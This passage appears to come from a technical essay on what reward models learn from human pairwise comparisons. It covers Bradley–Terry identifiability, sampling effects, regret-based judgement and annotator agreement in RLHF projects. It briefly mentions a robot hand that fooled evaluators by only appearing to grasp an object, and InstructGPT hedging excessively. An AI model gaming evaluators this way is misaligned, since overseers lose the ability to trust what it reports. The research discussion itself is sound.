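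Spizzirri also objects that partial orders only postpone the decision, because a system that has to produce one poem must still weigh the values, pick arbitrarily or ask someone. It's true that the system must choose somehow, but a developer can still avoid training it on an order that doesn't exist, for instance by leaving unranked pairs out of the data when training a language model directly on comparisons. The developer would then be drifting, in Chang's terms, because the choice between the two kinds of poem would depend largely on the tendencies the language model already had.

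## Does the data single out one reward function?

No amount of data will reveal an order in a hard choice, because there isn't one. But even when annotators have an order in mind, several score functions may fit their comparisons. Statisticians call a score function identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would single it out. If it isn't identifiable, something besides the annotators' choices determines the scores, such as which pairs the developer had them compare or what the developer assumes about how they judge.

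### What the comparisons contain

Developers usually begin by assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is true. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the records instead. For any two outputs that answer the same prompt, the records fix a preference probability:

preference probability of A over B = choices of A over B / all choices between A and B

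If annotators chose A 300 times and B 100 times, they chose A 75% of the time. With unlimited data, a developer would know this percentage for every pair that annotators compare, but the records would contain no other information about preferences. This is true whether the choices came from one person with settled tastes, a crowd that disagrees or an AI judge.

A reward model can't store a separate figure for each pair, because it gives each output a single score. A hundred replies to one prompt form 4,950 pairs, but their scores have only 99 independent gaps. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the preference probabilities exactly if, and only if, each output has a positive number h such that, for every compared pair,

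choices of A over B / choices of B over A = h(A) / h(B)

Here h is the strength in Bradley and Terry's original formula, and its logarithm is the score. If scores fit the choices among three outputs, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1, because every h cancels. Suppose annotators choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The model then predicts that they will choose A over C 82% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the product is 3 × 1.5 × 2/3 = 3, so no scores fit all three figures.

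The condition always holds when the developer draws the chosen output from one source and the rejected output independently from another. Suppose a strong language model writes reply A 6% of the time and a weak one writes it 2% of the time, while both are equally likely to write reply B. If the developer labels the strong model's replies as chosen, A will be the chosen reply in 75% of the pairs that contain both, and its score will be ln 3 above B's. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly even though no one has compared the replies. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence of a preference than Thurstone's consistency checks might suggest, at least when developers construct the pairs this way.

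Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit when someone makes the chosen reply by editing the rejected one, because the two are then linked.

### The closest fit

Training produces scores even when none fit exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show what they are by splitting the average loss in two:

average loss = constant + weight × average of KL(actual ‖ predicted)

The KL divergence for a pair measures how far the predicted preference probability is from the actual one, and is zero when they agree. Averaging over all the comparisons in the data weights each pair by how often annotators compare it. The fitted target is the closest Bradley–Terry fit to the preference probabilities, but which fit is closest depends on the choice of pairs. The weights don't matter if some set of scores fits every pair exactly. Otherwise, improving the fit for one pair worsens it for another, and the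 weights determine the compromise.

Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The odds are 2 to 1 for each choice, so their product is 8. One person could produce such a cycle by judging each pair by a different criterion, like the holidaymaker who compared skiing, hiking and the Bahamas. A group whose members disagree could also produce one.

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, A, B and C get the same score, as the three holidays did. Now suppose they compare A with B four times as often as either other pair. In every six comparisons, A appears five times and wins three of them on average (4 × 2/3 + 1/3). At the closest fit, the predicted number of wins equals the actual number. With C at 0, A at s and B at −s, this gives

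4σ(2s) + σ(s) = 3

which makes s about 0.23. Favouring a different pair rotates the result:

| Pair compared four times as often | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | all equal |
| A and B | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B and C | 0 | 0.23 | −0.23 | B, A, C |
| C and A | −0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | C, B, A |

The annotators' preferences are identical in every row, so the sampling determined the ranking. In the second row, the model predicts that annotators will choose A over C 56% of the time, but they choose C two thirds of the time. It also predicts the wrong majority preference between B and C. Collecting a million more comparisons in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in these scores.

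Sampling can also reverse a ranking when there is no cycle. In the example with 75%, 60% and 60%, majorities rank A first, B second and C third, and the scores follow the same order if annotators compare every pair equally often. But if annotators rarely compare B with C, the scores depend almost entirely on how B and C each do against A. B then scores 1.10 below A and C only 0.41 below, so C ranks above B even though 60% of annotators choose B over C.

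Pukdee and colleagues tested the closest-fit result by simulation. They took preference probabilities that fit the Bradley–Terry model and altered them so that they no longer fit but still had the same closest fit. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were typically within 0.1 of the same target in both cases. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data, a difference that the scores alone didn't reveal.

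### Margin and connectivity

In practice, developers have to estimate the scores from limited data. Pukdee and colleagues identify two things that make this easier. One is a large margin, or true gap between two scores. An error of 0.3 can reverse a gap of 0.2 but not a gap of 2. The other is connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the outputs. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, a developer could add 10 to the scores of both C and D without affecting the fit.

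Preference data for language models are close to this extreme. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast them with a public chatbot arena, where 130 systems took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A reply in a training set typically appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as replies, far too few to estimate a separate score for each reply. A reply's score therefore depends on which other texts the network treats as similar. The comparisons don't fully determine that, which is one reason reward models trained on the same data can disagree.

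Pukdee and colleagues also measured margin and connectivity for four public datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
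| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have larger margins than SHP but do worse, probably because they focus on safety and relate poorly to general requests. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule. The test's correct answers came from another reward model, so the last column shows agreement with that model, not with people.

### Pairs made by picking the best of several

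Developers often create pairs by having a language model write N replies to a prompt. A judge picks the best reply, and the developer pairs it with either the worst or a random one of the others. When N is 2, this is an ordinary comparison. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what scores a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume that a true reward exists and that the judge always picks the reply with the highest reward.

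They can give an exact answer if the rejected reply comes from a separate draw. A reply's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely it is to be the best of N than to turn up in a single draw. If the language model has many possible replies and no one of them is very likely, the gap between two replies is approximately

r(A) − r(B) = (N − 1) × ln(F(A) / F(B))

where F is the share of the language model's replies that are no better than the one in question. Suppose A is at the 90th percentile and B is at the median. The gap is 0.59 when N is 2, 1.76 when N is 4 and 8.8 when N is 16. The predicted share of choices for A rises from 64% to 85% and then to over 99.9%, although neither the replies nor their true rewards have changed.

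The gap also depends on the language model. If a weaker model writes more replies that are worse than B and fewer between B and A, so that B is at the 80th percentile and A is still at the 90th, the gap for N = 4 falls from 1.76 to 0.35. The true reward determines only the order of these scores, while the sizes of the gaps depend on N and on how many replies the language model writes that fall between the two in quality.

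In practice the rejected reply comes from the same batch, so the better reply wins every time a given pair appears. Training can then always lower the loss by widening the gap between their scores, and the gap's size depends on the network's limits. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, within such limits, the scores approach those of the simpler version as N grows. But with a larger N, the best replies also dominate the data, leaving fewer comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when judgements are scarce and a smaller one when generating replies is the main cost.

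### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put replies in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do and the Bradley–Terry model is optional. They propose an ordinary classifier that takes one reply at a time and predicts whether annotators chose it. They are right if a developer uses the scores only to pick the best of several replies, and in that case the effect of N on the gaps is harmless.

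Full RLHF, however, also uses the sizes of the reward gaps. When β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 1, a gap of 0.59 multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.8, a gap of 1.76 by almost 6, and a gap of 8.8 by several thousand. A developer who moves from pairs to batches of 16 without adjusting β could end up with a very different language model, even though the reward model ranks every reply as before.

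Sun and colleagues also assume that there is a true reward, and that annotators agree with it at least half the time, and more often when the difference in reward is larger. No true reward satisfies this assumption in the cycle of A, B and C, because every ranking contradicts at least one two-thirds majority. Their argument shows how little of the true reward a developer needs to recover if one exists, but it gives no reason to think that one does.

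### Total reward or regret

A developer also has to assume something about how annotators judge. When Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper on pairs of video clips, they assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they think this is usually wrong. In one of their examples, each step towards a goal costs one point. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual assumption predicts that annotators will choose each clip equally often.

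Knox and colleagues suggest that people respond to regret, which measures how much worse the actions in a clip are than the best ones available. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. Each step away wastes a point and means the agent will lose another getting back, so the two steps away have a total regret of 4. In the logistic version of their model, people choose the clip with the steps towards the goal 98% of the time. People who judge by regret would also prefer a car that scrapes a wall to avoid a crash over one that is heading for a wall but hasn't yet hit it.

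Researchers tested the two models by training people recruited online to play a delivery game. Players earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost at most a few points on any other step. Regret predicted people's choices between clips better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned using the regret model led to better play. This result may not carry over to judgements of chatbots, because conversations lack the game's known scoring system.

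The two models also differ in what one could learn from unlimited data. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between clips of equal length. But changing the reward for each step in the example from −1 to +1 makes it best to wander forever instead of going to the goal. Comparisons based on total reward can't distinguish these cases, but Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret can.

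The arbitrary zero point of the scores is harmless when a chatbot gives a single reply, but it may matter in a conversation. If a developer sums the scores over several turns, adding 10 to each score raises the total more for longer conversations.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by total reward. Training then produces an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is the expected future total reward from an action minus that from the best action. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward does no harm, because the best policy (rule for choosing actions) stays the same.

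Treating an estimate as a reward can make a robot perform worse. If the estimate assigns a slightly positive total to a route that returns to its starting point, the robot gains by repeating it forever. If every such route has a negative total, the robot has a reason to finish too soon. In 1,080 simulated runs, treating the estimate as a reward changed performance in 75, and the sign of the highest total among these circular routes correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of them.

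Knox and colleagues think this explains why the usual method works so well for chatbots. Developers train on comparisons of single replies and then have the chatbot maximise the score of each reply, ignoring later turns. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an optimal advantage, which already takes later turns into account. The code and the trained chatbot would be the same either way, but a score read as an optimal advantage measures how far a reply falls short of the best possible reply at that point, rather than how good the reply is.

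### What annotators believe

Annotators can also judge only what they think happened. Evaluators approved of OpenAI's robot hand when it only appeared to grasp an object. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating this as approval of the grasp the evaluators believed they had seen. In their model, people value behaviour according to its features, and their feedback depends on the features they believe it has.

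Suppose an annotator values accuracy, a confident tone or both, and assumes that every confident answer is accurate and every hesitant one is inaccurate. They rate confident answers 4 and hesitant ones 0. These ratings fit a reward function that gives 4 points for accuracy and none for confidence, one that gives 3 for accuracy and 1 for confidence, and one that gives none for accuracy and 4 for confidence. The three functions would give a confident but wrong answer 0, 1 and 4 points respectively, and more ratings of the same kind would not show which function is right.

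The developer could add a hesitant answer that the annotator can check and find accurate. If the annotator rates it 3, accuracy is worth 3 and confidence is worth 1. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that people believe they see linearly span all the combinations that can occur.

However, the developer has to know what people believe about each answer. Lang and Forré accept that an exact model of those beliefs is unrealistic, but show that a broader model can replace it if it covers every possibility the exact one allows. They suggest building the broader model from large AI models but don't test this, as their paper is theoretical.

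### Any reward can fit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who always chooses the accurate answer may value accuracy and choose well, value inaccuracy and always choose badly, or value nothing and choose out of habit.

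The same reversal works for the Bradley–Terry model. If we change the sign of every score and assume that annotators tend to choose the output they value less, all the predicted preference probabilities stay the same.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out one reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't rule out the explanation that the person values inaccuracy and chooses badly. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest, such as a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does.

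They argue that a sensible account of a person is likely to be more complex, because it has to include the details of many biases. They argue this part informally and call it a conjecture. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is very short. But choosing a language for that reason would mean deciding in advance which account is sensible.

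Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as choosing reasonably, and that these can't come from observation alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. For example, someone who sees a friend lose at chess assumes that the friend wanted to win.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

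Some of these ambiguities make no difference to the trained policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what unlimited data would leave undetermined about the reward function if annotators judged by total reward with Bradley–Terry noise. If the annotators compare complete runs of a task, two kinds of change to the reward function remain consistent with the data.

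Potential shaping changes a reward function by adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back on leaving. A robot that gains 5 points on entering the kitchen and loses 5 on leaving has no new reason to go there. The best policy stays the same in every environment, as long as the bonus is zero where the task ends and the developer adjusts it for any discounting of later rewards.

The other is a change in the reward for events that can't happen during training. For example, comparisons made in a house without stairs don't constrain the reward for falling downstairs at all. This matters only if the robot is later used in a building that has stairs.

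Perfectly consistent annotators narrow down the reward function less than noisy ones do, because their choices reveal only the order of the outcomes. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, and the safe one is better if it is 9. Consistent annotators would rank the prize above 0 and 0 above the loss in both cases.

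Skalse and colleagues therefore treat errorless comparisons as an exception to their finding that most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy. Comparisons between gambles would solve the problem, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggests. The example also limits Sun and colleagues' argument, since the right order isn't enough when actions have uncertain results.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for data that depend only on how good each action is on average, such as demonstrations by an expert. Suppose an action is equally likely to succeed or fail. Rewards of 10 for success and −10 for failure average 0, as do rewards of 4 and −4, so the expert behaves the same way in both cases. If the chance of success rises to 90% in a new environment, the averages become 8 and 3.2, and only an average of 8 makes the action better than a safe alternative worth 5. When the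 probabilities change for enough actions, the data barely constrain the learned reward in the new environment.

Regret is also calculated from averages of this kind, so comparisons based on it should have the same weakness. If Knox and colleagues are right about how people judge, human comparisons are a good guide to the best policy only where people made them.

### What could justify the missing assumptions

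Extra assumptions can restore a unique answer, at least up to harmless changes, and some of them can be tested. For example, a developer can have annotators judge the same three outputs many times and check whether the odds multiply to 1. But most training sets contain only one comparison per reply, and Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that their test of independence between chosen and rejected replies may be hard to apply to such complex data. A developer could also avoid the Bradley–Terry model by training a network to predict the preference probability of each pair directly. That network could represent the cycle, but the developer would still have to decide which of A, B and C the chatbot should say.

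Experiments can favour one account of how annotators choose over another, as the delivery game favoured regret over total reward. They can't rule out an account that predicts exactly the same choices, such as one in which every score is reversed and annotators try to choose the option they think is worse. The reason to reject that account is that people usually try to choose what they think is better. This assumption is very reasonable, but defenders of existing preferences who make it can't claim that the comparisons alone revealed what people value.

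The choice of pairs is harder to defend, because nothing about the annotators justifies comparing A with B four times as often as the other pairs. Even if all pairs are compared equally often, the scores depend on which outputs are in the set. If we add to the cycle a near-copy of B that annotators treat exactly like B, and compare every pair equally often, A now scores 0.17, both versions of B score 0, and C scores −0.17. A moves ahead because it has an extra opponent that it usually beats.

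Someone who thinks the procedure determines the standard can accept this ranking, since the choice of outputs is part of the procedure. They would still need a reason to prefer that procedure to one without the copy. In practice, the set of outputs often depends on what a language model happened to generate.

Developers can also try to make an assumption true rather than test whether it holds. They can draw chosen and rejected replies independently from two sources, which guarantees that the Bradley–Terry model fits, although the scores may then describe the sources more than anyone's preferences. Knox and colleagues suggest studying how to influence people to judge according to a chosen model. For example, a developer might tell annotators to judge how good a robot's decisions were and ignore luck. If they all did so, regret would be the right model of their choices, even if it would not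 have been without the instructions.

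## Do annotators judge by one standard, and does stating it help?

Telling annotators to judge a robot's decisions and ignore its luck helps only if they can follow the instruction and would judge differently without it. In two chatbot projects from 2022, OpenAI gave its annotators a written standard, while Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide what made an answer good.

### A written standard and an unwritten one

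Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They chose the contractors partly for how well their judgments agreed with the researchers' own. The contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The instructions for the final evaluations explain each criterion with examples. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. A truthful one doesn't invent details in a summary, and a harmless one treats people kindly and gives no bad real-world advice. When the criteria conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually come before helpfulness. Annotators may still prefer an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is high-stakes,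 such as giving medical advice. If two outputs are about equally helpful but faulty in different ways, annotators should ask which is more likely to harm the user.

The man whose father has pancreatic cancer asked a medical question, so the kind but inaccurate answer can't win just by being more helpful. But the instructions count psychological harm as harm, and the accurate answer may distress him, while the inaccurate one may lead him to put off urgent decisions. The instructions probably favour the accurate answer, but annotators have to predict how he would react, and two careful annotators could predict differently.

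When the contractors ranked outputs for training, however, they put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues say they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that prioritizing these in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The reward model was therefore fitted to a different target from the intended one, even if every contractor followed the instructions perfectly.

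For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic looked for crowdworkers who wrote well and had varied conversations with the chatbot, guessing that such people would also judge well. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of stricter checks. But when the team reviewed the crowdworkers' work, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

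The Anthropic team did set part of the standard. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. When someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to handle both, presumably because the standard that applied was usually clear from the request.

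Bai and colleagues also told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful. But the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have checked with a click. Annotators who are told a standard may still lack the time or inclination to apply it.

### What agreement rates can show

If annotators judge by one standard, they should usually agree. The researchers behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave annotators instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. They still found significant disagreement among people who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent. Later projects, beginning with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), report how often people agree about pairs of outputs, where chance agreement is 50%:

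| Project | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | annotators with one another | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | screened annotators with one another | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | unscreened annotators with one another | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |

OpenAI's written instructions may not explain the gap between its agreement figures and Anthropic's, because the projects used different prompts and only Anthropic's figure compares annotators with researchers. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the 320 or so examples behind Anthropic's figure were unrepresentative. OpenAI's figures don't show that screening produced a shared standard, because the contractors who skipped it agreed with one another more often than those who were screened. They don't show that screening did harm either, because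 Ouyang and colleagues recruited the unscreened group to see whether other people would also prefer InstructGPT, not to test the screening.

Very different ways of judging can produce an agreement rate of 73%. Suppose everyone shares a standard but makes random slips, and each person picks the better output with probability p. Two people agree when both pick the better output or both slip:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

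This makes p about 0.84. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and annotators split evenly on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73%, because two people agree on half of the disputed pairs by chance.

In the case of random slips, a perfect reward model would predict 84% of individual choices. In the other case, no reward model could predict more than 73%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices by people in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices by the group left out. The small drop suggests that the groups judged in similar ways. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether the reward models had a lot left to learn or almost nothing.

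The researchers on the summaries project agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the most difficult comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can therefore increase agreement on particular pairs, but this result doesn't show that it increases agreement on pairs they hadn't discussed. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so at least some of the disagreement behaved like random error.

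### When ratings and choices conflict

If annotators had a single scale in mind, they should usually favour the same response whether they scored two separately or chose between them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. In both tasks, they were asked to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgement.

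Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and choices disagreed in about 60% of 500 comparisons. In most of these disagreements (45% of all comparisons), one method produced a winner and the other a tie. That is hardly a contradiction, since someone may rate two responses 6 and still like one slightly better. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner. If ratings and choices were unrelated, that share would be about half.

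Some reversals probably come from ordinary disagreement between people, because different annotators seem to have given the ratings and the choices in at least some cases. The pairs with inconsistent feedback were also closer in perceived quality, as one would expect if everyone applied the same standard with some noise.

However, differences between people can't explain the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI judge that both rated responses individually and compared them in pairs. It reversed its preference in 8.9% of about 42,000 comparisons, or 38% of those in which both methods produced a winner. Annotators' explanations also suggest that the format can change what people look for, which Chang calls the covering value. In one example, annotators comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating them individually penalised the denser one for being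 dense and for failing to follow the task.

The format human evaluators used also affected which reward model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI judge's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. When evaluators compared the results with responses from an older OpenAI model, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of comparisons on its own, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When evaluators instead rated responses individually, the reward model trained on ratings improved the result by 5 percentage points and the one trained on choices by 4.3.

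### Teaching people how to judge

Researchers can change how people judge without changing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game like the one that compared regret with total reward. Someone judging by total reward may prefer a clip in which the vehicle collects more coins, while someone judging by regret prefers one in which it takes the best route.

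All the participants learned how the game awarded points. One group then learned to calculate total reward, another learned to calculate regret, and a control group learned neither. Ten people in each group judged the same 50 pairs of clips. Each trained group's choices fit the method it had learned significantly better than the control group's choices did.

When annotators followed a standard more closely, their choices did not always produce a better reward function. Teaching people to use regret made a program that learned from their choices more likely to play almost perfectly. People taught to use total reward followed their instructions, but learning from their choices gave comparatively poor results.

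When people moved on to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth, those trained to use total reward still tended to do so, but the training in regret had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. This is a problem for anyone who wants annotators to apply a complicated standard to many kinds of prompt.

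A cue alone can shift people's choices. In another experiment, with 124 people, some participants saw each clip's total reward and others saw its regret, but they weren't told to use these figures. Their choices became more consistent with whichever measure they saw. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

These experiments are good evidence that people can learn a standard when someone can calculate the right answer. But nobody can calculate how much wit should count in judging a poem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators overrode their own judgement because they thought their answers would train a system. Drawing on a 2026 paper by D'Alonzo and colleagues, they argue that annotators' choices are more like survey answers than observations of stable preferences.

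Survey answers depend on the question, so unclear instructions can create apparent disagreement, as Coyne suggests. The same person might think both that most people would find a joke offensive and that a chatbot should be free to tell it.

### Which disagreements a statement can settle

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists causes of disagreement in two datasets, based on a reading of 100 examples from each in which annotators' preferences diverged. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 from each to see whether they agreed about the causes. Annotators disagreed about how long a response should be and how to organise it, and about responses suited to users with different backgrounds or goals. Some disagreements were matters of personal taste. Others concerned refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

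A developer could settle many disputes about length and layout with a written standard, such as one that asks for short answers without bullet points. Earlier research found that annotators as a group favour longer responses, but *Diverging Preferences* shows that individuals often disagree about length, so such a standard would go against many annotators' preferences.

Disputes about the user's goals are harder to settle, because the annotator may lack the necessary information. Someone who asks how vaccines work could be a nurse or a ten-year-old, and the annotator can't learn which from general instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked contractors whether outputs were potentially harmful. They dropped the question because contractors had to speculate too much about how people would use the outputs.

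In matters of taste, a rule can make annotators agree more often without making their preferences more alike. If a developer told annotators to prefer neat rhymes, almost all of them would choose the neatly rhymed goldfish poem, including those who find the other one funnier. The agreement rate would rise, but the data would mostly show that annotators can recognise a neat rhyme.

### Do stated criteria account for rankings?

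For *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries what standards they used to judge answers. Each participant saw up to 20 made-up prompts on subjects where values matter, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated six criteria from −10 (the answer should strongly avoid this) to 10 (the answer should certainly do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria.

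After removing unusable entries, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of about 15 per prompt. They released the full set and a shorter list for each prompt, usually with four criteria. To make the short lists, they used language models to merge similar criteria, then kept highly rated ones that didn't conflict.

An answer's score depends on which criteria it meets. For the original answers, scores from the full list of criteria put 61% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking, and scores from the short list did so for 58%, compared with 50% by chance. The people who supplied and rated the criteria had just ranked these same answers, so one might have expected a closer match.

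The scores matched people's preferences better in a follow-up study with 982 people, of whom 297 were new. Participants ranked three answers to each of 140 prompts. One was the crowd's original favourite. The other two were a language model's rewrites of it, one meant to meet more of the criteria and the other meant only to be clearer and more helpful. The scores matched the crowd's order for about three quarters of pairs, but individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time.

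Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly, because the studies used different answers. The follow-up shows that the criteria are somewhat related to what people prefer. It is less informative about why people ranked the original answers as they did, because one of the new answers was written with the criteria in mind.

People may have ranked by a standard despite the gaps between scores and rankings. They may have left out criteria that mattered to them, or found them hard to put into words. Averaging across people can also hide individual consistency. Suppose half the participants want an answer on basic income to take a side, the other half want balance, and everyone ranks accordingly. The average rating of each criterion could then be close to zero, even though each person's criteria perfectly explain their own ranking. A more direct test would compare each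 person's ratings with their own ranking.

### Conflicts, weights and readings

Even when people agree on criteria, annotators need discretion to apply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares this to the discretion of judges, who decide cases that the law leaves open. Annotators need it when principles conflict or when none settles the matter. They may use it arbitrarily, and a model trained on their choices may not learn to use it as they did. In safety datasets, the researchers found that trained models developed their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles, which they think calls into question the point of having principles at all.

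That conclusion is too strong for easy cases. Annotators can use a principle of truthfulness to reject the answer that recommends herbal tea instead of chemotherapy, without deciding how much kindness counts. But removing conflicts from a list of principles doesn't remove the need for discretion. For a CoVal prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion on the full list is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The short list contains neither, so it avoids this conflict but doesn't help annotators choose between an answer that discusses Islam and one that doesn't.

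The weights also leave room for choice. For the full list, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people give one criterion an average of 6, and a participant adds another and rates it 10. Nobody else rated the criteria that participants added, so the second has only one rating. If each of two answers meets one of these criteria, their scores before scaling depend on the rule:

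| Rule for weighting the criteria | Answer meeting the criterion rated by 16 people | Answer meeting the criterion rated by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating × fourth root of number of raters | 12 | 10 |
| Average rating only | 6 | 10 |
| All criteria count equally | 1 | 1 |

The participants' ratings are the same in every row, but the winner changes. Hitzig and colleagues weight the criteria in the short list equally and acknowledge that there is no single correct way to combine the ratings. Adding up the ratings also rewards answers that address every criterion, and they warn that a system trained on such scores could become wordy or satisfy criteria only superficially.

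People can also read a criterion in different ways. Another CoVal prompt comes from a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion on the short list is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat's answer urges respect for others but leaves blanks for the parent to fill in with the family's own beliefs. This counts as meeting the criterion in the published scores. A stricter reader might disagree, which would lower the answer's score from two out of four to one. The same list includes keeping a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, which is hard to reconcile with affirming a moral view.

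A criterion can also have unintended effects. OpenAI told its contractors to reward outputs that admitted uncertainty, which is a good criterion for a prognosis but much less so for a question with a fairly predictable answer. When someone asked what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, InstructGPT said that there were too many unpredictable factors and listed several outcomes, although the pumpkin would probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction is part of the reason InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much.

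A rubric does make such choices easier to inspect. If two people disagree about whether an answer to the parent should encourage unconditional love, a developer can remove that criterion and see whether the ranking changes. With only a record of which answers people preferred, the developer would first have to guess the source of the disagreement.

The developer still has to choose the weights. One option is to use whichever weights best predict people's preferences, much as RUBRIC-ARROW does with whole rubrics. A rubric that favoured the accurate answer about cancer would then count as mistaken if most annotators had chosen the kind one. The other option is for the developer to set the priorities itself, as OpenAI did for high-stakes tasks. This can settle questions that annotators' choices leave open, but the developer then needs some reason other than those choices to think the priorities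 are right.

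## What many people's comparisons add up to

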